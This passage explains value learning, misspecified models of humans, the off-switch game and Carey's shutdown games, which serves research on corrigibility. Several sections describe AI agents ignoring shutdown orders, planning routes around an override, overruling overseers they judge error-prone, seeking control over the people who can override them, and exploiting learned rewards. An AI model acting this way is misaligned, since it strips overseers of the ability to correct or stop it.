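Some evidence for this comes from experiments. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards to train agents on Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function gave it credit for being close to success.

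The theorems apply less directly to the training of chatbots. The first covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. With longer pieces of behaviour, the program learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Chatbot trainers also usually compare complete answers to a single prompt, and a model that gets one score for a whole answer has no intermediate state to stay in. The risk is greater for agents that work for long periods and collect learned rewards along the way. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder that learns to value a patient's brief success in resisting a compulsion, so it keeps producing brief successes and never completes the cure.

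They also apply the argument to switching an AI off. If the overseer wants an agent to shut down, she values steps towards shutdown, and a learned reward function may reward them. The agent could then keep taking such steps indefinitely, because it would stop earning the reward once it shut down.

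## What happens when the true values are not among the hypotheses

A learner that starts with a wrong view of human values can correct it from evidence as long as its prior gives the true values some probability, however small, and it is right about how values are linked to behaviour.

The example of the overseer who travels to work by bus or on foot shows how fast this correction can be. Suppose she cares about fresh air and chooses as the noisily rational formula predicts with $\beta$ at 1, so she walks on 73% of mornings. The learner begins with a probability of 0.80 that she cares about time instead. Each walk multiplies the odds in favour of fresh air by $e$, about 2.7, and each bus ride divides them by $e$. In thirty mornings she will typically walk 22 times and ride 8 times, which takes the odds from 4 to 1 against fresh air to about 300,000 to 1 in favour. If the learner had started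 at a million to one against, six weeks would usually be enough to make fresh air the more probable hypothesis.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) apply this property to a robot that infers what a person wants from her orders. Citing work by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, they note that if the prior gives the true reward a non-zero probability, the mean of the robot's posterior approaches the true reward. But under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the person does. The same is true of a hypothesis that nobody thought to include.

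### Confidence without truth

When the truth is missing, Bayes' rule goes on working as before, and the remaining hypotheses share all the confidence between them. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where that confidence goes. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to what really happens. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $P(y)$ is how often an observation $y$ really occurs and $Q(y)$ is how often a hypothesis predicts it, the divergence is

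$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the predictions match the real frequencies, and large when a hypothesis gives a low probability to something that happens often. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. Economists also use Berk's theorem to study people who learn with a wrong model of the world, as *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) explains.

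Suppose people choose option A over option B 60% of the time, and the learner has only two hypotheses. One predicts that people choose A 90% of the time, and the other predicts 40%. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the 40% hypothesis by 0.4/0.9, and each choice of B multiplies them by 0.6/0.1. If the learner starts with even odds and sees 60 choices of A and 40 of B, the odds in favour of the 40% hypothesis become

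$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.9}\right)^{60} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.1}\right)^{40} \approx 10^{10}$$

The learner now favours the 40% hypothesis over the 90% hypothesis by about ten billion to one, although both are false. The divergence is 0.31 for the 90% hypothesis and 0.08 for the 40% hypothesis, and this gap multiplies the odds by ten with every ten choices. Only about 60 choices would cancel a prior that favoured the 90% hypothesis by a million to one.

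The winning hypothesis also wrongly implies that people prefer B, so a learner that acted on it would give them B. The 90% hypothesis exaggerates how much people prefer A, but it would have led to the right action. It lost because it predicted that choices of B would be rare, and they weren't.

Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle when two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth. If people choose A half the time and the hypotheses predict 40% and 60%, each choice moves the odds between them up or down by a factor of 1.5. Over thousands of choices, the learner will become almost certain of one hypothesis, later almost certain of the other, and will keep switching. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports that Bayesian inference can also fail to concentrate on the closest hypothesis, and proposes a repair.

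The closest hypothesis depends on the situations the learner sees. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose own actions affect their data. Their beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit the data from the mix of actions they have taken so far. A learner that plans the overseer's journeys and offers her the park only on sunny days will settle on the hypothesis that best explains her behaviour on those days. If it then changes what it offers, a different false hypothesis may become the closest one.

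The same pattern appears when developers train language models on human comparisons. The usual formula for such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, is the noisily rational formula for two options. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares training on two artificial datasets, one that follows the formula and one that breaks it. Both datasets have the same closest Bradley-Terry reward. As the number of comparisons rises from 128 to 32,768, the learned reward approaches this closest reward in both cases, but the predictions remain further from the truth on the data that break the formula.

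*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds a related problem in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. When the language model can't represent the true reward, the method finds the closest reward the model can represent, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. Changing how often each pair appears can therefore change the result, even if nobody's preferences have changed. The trained model may reverse some of the preferences in its data, or earn less reward on average than before training.

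### How a model of a person goes wrong

The two-hypothesis example is artificial, but in inverse reinforcement learning the hypotheses can leave out the truth in many realistic ways. This can happen before the learner infers anything about values, when it decides what counts as an action. Most experiments supply a clean record of situations and choices. A learner that watches a video of two pilots gets only frames, often with gaps between them, and has to recognise that a slight nod was an instruction. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, the learner also has to decide whether the blow is evidence about his values. Software that labels actions in videos will treat it as evidence or not, but the learner can't check that choice against the data because it never observes the mental process that led to the blow.

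Records of computer use avoid some of this because every click is already a labelled action, but they leave out people who rarely use computers and preferences that computer use doesn't reveal.

A learner can also be wrong about what a person knows. Someone who has forgotten the password to her savings account may stop checking it, and a learner that assumes she remembers everything will conclude that she has lost interest in her savings. Biases in planning have similar effects. Suppose an employee has nine days to write a tedious report, cares a great deal about it, and leaves it until the last day. The learner assumes that on any given day she has a 0.7 probability of writing it if she cares and a 0.1 probability if she doesn't. Each day of waiting therefore divides the odds that she cares by three. If the odds start even, after eight days they are 6,561 to 1 against. Writing the report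 on the ninth day multiplies the odds by only seven, so the learner remains confident, at about 940 to 1, that she doesn't care about it.

A learner whose hypotheses included procrastination would expect the delay and wouldn't draw this conclusion. If the learner instead allowed only for an unknown amount of random error, it could attribute the whole episode to noise once the report was done. It would then avoid the false conclusion but learn almost nothing about what she values.

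Long-term plans can mislead a value learner because most of the behaviour they produce looks like the pursuit of a different goal. Imagine a student who dislikes studying but does it for 99 days to pass an exam on the hundredth. The hypothesis that she enjoys studying predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. The hypothesis that she wants to pass predicts all 100, but only if the learner has an accurate account of how studying leads to passing. A small error in that account could make this hypothesis predict fewer than 99 days correctly, and the learner would then favour the wrong one. If someone offered the student a quicker way to qualify, the learner would wrongly expect her to turn it down.

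The right hypothesis might also predict details, such as which chapters she reads and when she stops, but those details can only support it if they are in the data. Internet companies hold many short records of many people, and their longer records mainly cover what people do online. A record may include the course notes she opened but not the exam and the job that followed.

In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, the learner inferred a biased person's values far less accurately when it treated them as noisily rational than when it knew about the bias. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward because a better one was out of sight. The learner that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the better one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on imperfect people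 also assumes their way of choosing stays the same over time, which isn't true of people who are still learning what they like or how to get it.

### How sensitive the inferred reward is

Every model of human behaviour is at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether a slight error in the model produces only a slight error in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this.

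Hong and colleagues prove a discouraging theorem about problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. It shows that for any assumed model and any record of actions, one can construct a person whose true reward is far from the inferred one, even though the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and the recorded actions are the ones that person is most likely to take. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

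In a simple illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She really wants low numbers, but she wildly overvalues a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that her overall behaviour barely departs from the model. If the learner sees only one choice, and that choice is 1, it infers that she wants high numbers. The example depends on the bias falling exactly where the learner happens to look, which the authors consider unlikely in practice.

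The encouraging theorem gives an upper limit on the expected error. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The expectation on the right is over the situations the person actually meets. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error in her inferred values. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter increases, it must not become attractive again as the parameter increases further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But the assumption can fail in ordinary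 problems. In one of the paper's examples, a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

The limit can also be very high. For a person who misjudges how her actions affect the world, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most the size of her misjudgement times $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000.

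In all their experiments, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward, a more favourable result than this limit would suggest. In small grids, simulated people underestimated a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction or gave too little weight to the future, and the learner had to infer how much they valued a distant goal. In the video game *Lunar Lander*, the learner had to infer where the player was trying to land.

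Ten people were also recorded playing the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program trained to imitate them served as the true human policy. The learner inferred the landing place steadily more accurately as its assumed model approached this policy. These results are encouraging, but in each experiment the learner had to find only one unknown number in the reward function and already knew the rest.

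Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached more pessimistic conclusions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which examines which errors in the model do no harm. A learner that assumes people are perfectly optimal can't tolerate any error, but one that assumes they are noisily rational still finds the best policy if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. Systematic biases can break that condition, as with the employee who does the wrong thing on eight days out of nine. If this learner must rank all policies correctly, for example because the best one isn't available, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong value of $\beta$.

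In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then measured how large the errors can be. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Two functions picked at random are almost always about 0.5 apart.

One of their theorems shows that if behaviour depends continuously on reward, small changes in observed behaviour can correspond to opposite values. For example, a person who is almost indifferent acts almost at random, and so does someone with exactly the opposite weak preferences, so a learner can easily mistake one for the other. Excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and have no effect on which policy is better.

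Another theorem concerns the discount factor. Suppose a person can go straight to her destination, for a reward of 1, or take a two-step detour. The table shows two reward functions for the detour and the detour's value under each at two discount factors.

| Reward for the first step | Reward for the second step | Value at 0.90 | Value at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 90 | −98.8 | 1.08 | 0.09 |

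At a discount factor of 0.90, the detour is worth 1.08 under both functions, so a person with either one behaves the same way. At 0.91, the first function still favours the detour but the second favours going straight. If a learner assumes 0.91 when the person it watches discounts at 0.90, it will draw the same conclusion about her whichever function she has. Because the two functions favour different choices at 0.91, that conclusion must be wrong for at least one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that the worst-case distance is at least 0.5 for any error in the discount factor, however small. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to have the exact number.

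They prove the same for errors about the results of actions. On a slippery grid, for example, a person who tries to go right might be equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, so we can't tell from her behaviour which one she has. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first rewards her for going right and the second punishes her for it.

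This result matters for an AI that is more capable than people. A person's plans often go wrong, so her choices reveal only how much she values the possible results of trying, on average. A more capable AI could deliberately bring about any one of those results, and her behaviour may not reveal which she wanted. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right policy once the dynamics change, even when the learner's model of the person is correct.

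Different assumptions explain why Hong and colleagues can put an upper limit on the harm from a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error can do serious harm. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes pairs like the one in the table. They also measure error by the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

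However, Skalse and Abate's results are worst cases. A single bad pair of reward functions is enough to establish them, and few people would assign a value of 90 to setting out and −98.8 to arriving. Skalse and Abate accept that a learner might avoid the problem if it knew in advance that such functions were implausible, as long as it didn't also exclude the true one. Its safety would then depend even more on its prior.

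*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an error in the model does little harm if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward function close to her true one. She might be slightly mistaken about the purpose of a task, for example. A learner using the reward function it infers then does about as well in new environments as the person does, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's general theorem that a model tolerates an error only if the person acts as the model predicts for slightly different values. The employee who puts off her report doesn't meet this condition, because no small change in her values would make a noisily rational person behave as she does. The guarantee is also only that the learner will do about as well as the person, whereas ambitious value learning aims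 to do better.

### Whether the learner can notice

A learner that could tell when its hypotheses were inadequate might avoid much of this harm by relying on them less. It can test for this by comparing the winning hypothesis's predictions with the data. The posterior isn't enough, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. In the example with 100 choices, the winning hypothesis predicts about 40 choices of A, and the learner sees 60. If the hypothesis were true, a count that high would occur in fewer than one in ten thousand such sets of choices.

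Milli and colleagues built a check of this kind into their robot. In their simulations, a person repeatedly orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to obey or do something it expects her to like better. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as its speed or its cost, and the person knows the weights. The robot estimates them by finding the weights that make her orders so far most probable. If it is wrong about how rational she is, it still acts the same, because the error only changes the scale of the weights. The same error can change the actions of a robot that averages over its posterior, because the rationality it assumes also determines how far her orders move it from its prior.

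Errors in the list of features are more serious. The true reward in the simulations depended on ten features. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than a robot with the correct list, but they still learned to do as well as possible because they could learn to give the extra features no weight. Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than if they had followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. Extra features let the learner represent more possible values, but they don't correct a wrong model of human mistakes.

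A single order is easy to explain if the robot has a good list of features, because some set of weights will nearly always make that order the best action. The check relies on this, since with a poor list there are often no such weights. A robot with only one feature on its list could explain just two of the ten possible orders, the action with the most of that feature and the action with the least.

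The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimates. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. If they would have nearly every time, it starts to act on its own estimates. Otherwise, it treats its list of features as probably incomplete and keeps obeying. Robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with complete lists did no worse in the long run.

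More recent work tries to fill gaps as well as detect them. A robot may know that a feature exists but have seen too little to tell whether the person cares about it. For example, she may have shown it how to carry a cup only when there was no laptop on the table. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses targeted explanations from people to recover the intended reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the gaps a robot has detected to correct its posterior and choose which comparisons to ask the person about. The second method starts with a fixed list of features, so the robot's questions can't reveal a feature that is missing from it.

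All these checks look for a mismatch between the learner's predictions and its observations, but some errors produce little or no mismatch. The degenerate explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem predict behaviour perfectly. The student who studies for 99 days produces only one surprise in a hundred. A learner that can adjust its estimate of how noisy people are may also attribute a mismatch to more noise.

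Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example aimed at the ten-order test. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game.) A person repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one. Because of a programming error, the learner records both as the same action, and whenever it chooses that action, it performs the worse one. During the test, the person orders the better action every time. The learner sees her order the one action it knows about, predicts this perfectly and passes. From then on it performs the worse action at every step, and the losses grow without limit.

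Carey argues that errors like this are realistic. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is far beyond any computer, so designers will have to use approximations, and each one could leave something out. The better action in the example could even be shutting down, and Carey constructs other cases in which a faulty learner has no reason to obey a shutdown order.

The overseer would notice the fault at once, because the learner keeps doing something other than what she asks. But when she repeats the order, the learner counts it as another request for what it is already doing, so her attempts to correct it make its model look more accurate.

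## Why uncertainty about values can make an AI accept correction

Carey's faulty learner learns nothing from the overseer's orders because none of its hypotheses gives them the meaning she intends. If a learner's hypotheses include the truth, and it is uncertain about what she wants and models her as better informed, then her attempt to stop it is useful information. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a value learner to accept correction, and it comes from work on assistance games.

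### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The definition lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state after a pair of actions, and a discount factor. It also includes a reward function with a hidden parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants. Chance draws $\theta$ at the start from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At every step, both players receive

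$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $s$ is the current state and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions.

Like the AI in Bostrom's envelope example, the robot in an assistance game has the fixed goal of maximising the human's reward. If it sees that a person drinks coffee every morning, it learns that she wants coffee and brings her some. This avoids a problem with plain inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot that adopted the reward function it inferred would want coffee for itself.

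Because the two players share a reward, the human also gains by teaching the robot what she values. Suppose she can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If $\theta$ is 0.52, her own best output is two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that assumes she is maximizing the value of her own output will infer only that $\theta$ is above one half. It will estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of her own output by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

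An overseer who knows that a learner is watching may act differently from one who thinks she is alone. A learner that ignores this has a wrong model of her, even if she is perfectly rational.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to her by announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

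Acting is worth the expected value of $U$, so the best the robot can do without her is the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so deferring is worth the expected value of whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. Since that quantity is never below $U$ and never below 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

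Deferring to a rational human is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

| What the robot does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
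| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a rational human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot gains 4 by deferring because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Deferring is still better when the robot is nearly sure the action is good, but the gain is smaller. At a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, and once the robot is certain, deferring gains it nothing.

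The gain from deferring depends on the spread of the robot's beliefs about $U$ as well as their average. If those beliefs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, deferring is worth about 3.1 more than acting. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the gain is less than 0.01.

This depends on a connection between her decision and $U$. If lightning switched the waiting robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and acting 2, so the robot would do better to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Soares and others, who tried to modify a given utility function so that an agent would allow its own shutdown. At best, the modified agent was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In an assistance game, the robot has a positive reason to leave the switch alone,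 because it treats the press as evidence about its goal.

An agent that considers its goal settled has no such reason to accept correction. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if the agent also trusts its own competence, it will treat human override purely as a risk to the goal. Even a goal of promoting human welfare would not remove the incentive to prevent an override, because the agent could make one less likely without harming anyone. If only a few people can exercise the override, gaining control over them would barely lower the population's total welfare. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that is uncertain of its objective and meets the conditions of the off-switch game. The source and accuracy of a value learner's uncertainty are therefore very important.

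### When the overseer makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability $p$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-p) + 0.4 \times (-10) \times p = 6 - 10p$$

Acting is still worth 2, so it becomes the better choice once $p$ exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the learner gives probability $q$ to the action being good, and $q$ is above one half, acting is better once the overseer's chance of being wrong, $p$, exceeds the learner's own, $1-q$. A learner that is 90% sure will overrule an overseer who errs more than one time in ten, and a learner that is 99% sure will overrule one who errs more than one time in a hundred.

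People would sometimes want an AI not to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler has little idea, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a learner that is confident in a false view of an adult's values would treat her the same way.

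If the overseer is noisily rational, she makes fewer errors when the stakes are higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, she makes the wrong decision 27% of the time when the action is worth ±10, but less than once in 20,000 when it is worth ±100. The learner then has most reason to defer when a mistake would be most serious. This is reassuring only if people judge better when more is at stake. They may judge poorly in some very high-stakes decisions, such as those about unfamiliar technology or the distant future.

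For a learner with normally distributed beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the learner's beliefs about $U$, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the overseer allows an action worth $U$. The derivative $\pi'$ measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the learner's best guess. The last term is the learner's expected loss if she overruled it at random. Deferring is worthwhile when the learner's uncertainty and the overseer's responsiveness are together large enough to outweigh that loss.

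A designer might try to guarantee deference by making the learner extremely uncertain, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that serves many customers and receives a noisy signal of what each one wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its usefulness, which fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) describes the same balance between a robot that is too sure to defer to an irrational person and one that defers too often to be useful.

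In those models, the robot's uncertainty is given. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn from preferences that the human reports. They prove that a robot always stays under the supervision of a rational human, but stays under the supervision of a human with limited rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function. The earlier example shows why. A learner that keeps only its best estimate values the action at exactly 2, so it values deferring to an overseer who errs with probability $p$ at $2(1-p)$. That is below 2 for any $p$ above zero, so this learner would always bypass her.

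Benavoli and colleagues also point out that training can make a person look less rational than she is. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers from a language model, with no option to call them incomparable. Someone who can't rank two answers may pick one today and the other next week. The learner will treat this inconsistency as error, and the more error it infers, the less reason it has to defer to her.

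Asking her can also take time or attention. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that the off-switch result depends on human feedback carrying no penalty. In the example with a rational overseer, the learner will ask at any penalty below 4. But if it is 95% sure the action is good, it will act without asking once the penalty exceeds 0.5.

### Obedience and value

Milli and colleagues also measure what their order-taking robot gains by disobeying. They define its obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with a robot that follows every order:

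$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n, a_n) - R(s_n, o_n)\big]$$

In round $n$, $s_n$ is the situation, $o_n$ is the order and $a_n$ is what the robot does. The difference is zero whenever the robot obeys, so the robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

The best possible robot chooses the action that is best under its average estimate of a person's reward parameters. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot never expects to do worse than one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, the share of orders it obeys falls towards the share that are optimal. If the person gives the best order 80% of the time, a robot that has learned her values exactly will follow 80% of her orders and overrule the rest. When the person is less rational, the robot's eventual advantage over an obedient one is larger, but it learns more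 slowly because her orders are noisier evidence of her values.

This trade-off is built into ambitious value learning, which aims to improve on the overseer's decisions. When the learner becomes confident and stops doing what she asks, she may not be able to tell whether it has understood her values or misunderstood them. The proofs also assume a correct model, which the robots with missing features didn't have.

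### Private knowledge and misread signals

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and more. But a very capable AI is likely to know things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI with private information may do better by bypassing even a perfectly rational human.

Their example involves deleting files. The overseer's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

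| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, she must decide without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and defers only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. Old code can do little harm and may do good, so her refusals on version 1.0 would lose more value than asking her permission could save. The best joint plan therefore has the AI act without asking her half the time, even though both players want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

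If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly in all four cases, and deferring would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. But giving the human more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the AI defer less often in the best joint plan. An overseer who wants a learner to accept correction therefore needs a full account of what it knows, which may be hard to get from a system that knows far more than she can take in.

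Even a learner that stays uncertain can misread a correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants one of two possible shapes. With two blocks in place, her shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot gives her shape a probability of 0.3, and she places a block at the side. A robot that interprets her moves as if she were building alone expects someone who wanted her shape to do this every time, and someone who wanted the other shape to do it half the time. Its probability for her shape rises only to 0.46, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong structure. If she had put her own block on top, her shape would already have been impossible. She can't prevent the mistake whenever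 this robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the wrong shape. More confidence in her rationality doesn't help, because her move was rational for either shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made that clear by putting a block on top. Since she didn't, the robot concludes that she wants both blocks at the side, and it completes her shape whatever its starting beliefs. The proof covers games in which she can signal any goal without losing value. If she isn't signalling, however, she could want the other shape, happen to start with the side block, and now get the wrong structure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this kind of robot still gives her more control, because for each shape she has a move that leads to it.

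### Carey's shutdown games

The off-switch theorem holds only if the learner gives some probability to its plan being bad. Carey shows how a programming error can make the learner rule this out while leaving it uncertain about everything else.

In the basic game, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows $\theta$ and recommends an action. In 90% of cases the AI has the right reward function, but in the other 10% a sign error makes it value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty AI is still unsure whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

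The sign error and a $\theta$ of 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and each results in a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the total would be −0.6, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

Adding an off switch makes no difference if the AI decides whether to obey it. After the faulty AI chooses the risky action, she can order it to shut down, which has a value of 0. The AI expects a value of 2 or 54 from continuing, so it continues.

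Carey next considers an AI with a hard-coded override, which makes it shut down on command whatever its calculations favour. The human now has a good strategy. She recommends the safe action, and if the AI takes the risky one anyway, she orders it to shut down. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

The override works because it doesn't rely on the part of the AI that contains the error. However, the AI knows about the override and can plan around it. In the next version of the game, it can take a route that never passes through the point where the shutdown command works. The faulty AI takes that route to avoid any chance of a shutdown order, and the loss is 50 again.

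Carey tests several repairs. If the designers give the AI a large reward for shutting down, a working AI shuts down too, and the game's value is 0. A subtler repair, based on an idea by Stuart Armstrong, gives the AI a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected from continuing. This restores the good result if the detour leaves the AI slightly worse off, because the AI then has no reason to take it. But if the detour brings a small benefit, such as letting the AI reuse the button's parts, the AI takes it and the loss returns. If the designers make the AI indifferent at every point, its choice is undefined. A rule that the AI should follow the human whenever it is indifferent would then apply to every decision that affects the chance of shutdown, and the AI would lose the autonomy that made it useful.

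Carey's probabilities and payoffs are invented, so the games don't show how often such errors would occur. They do show that uncertainty protects the overseer only against errors that the learner considers possible. In an everyday example from the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an AI is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, but she asks for chocolate. The AI may decide that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes, and serve vanilla.

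Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, along with a learner that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. The module should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't provide one. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for evading one. They prove that this meets the requirements that an AI shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause the command, and otherwise be useful. Designers would still have to implement the priority correctly, but that is a much smaller job than specifying every human value without error.

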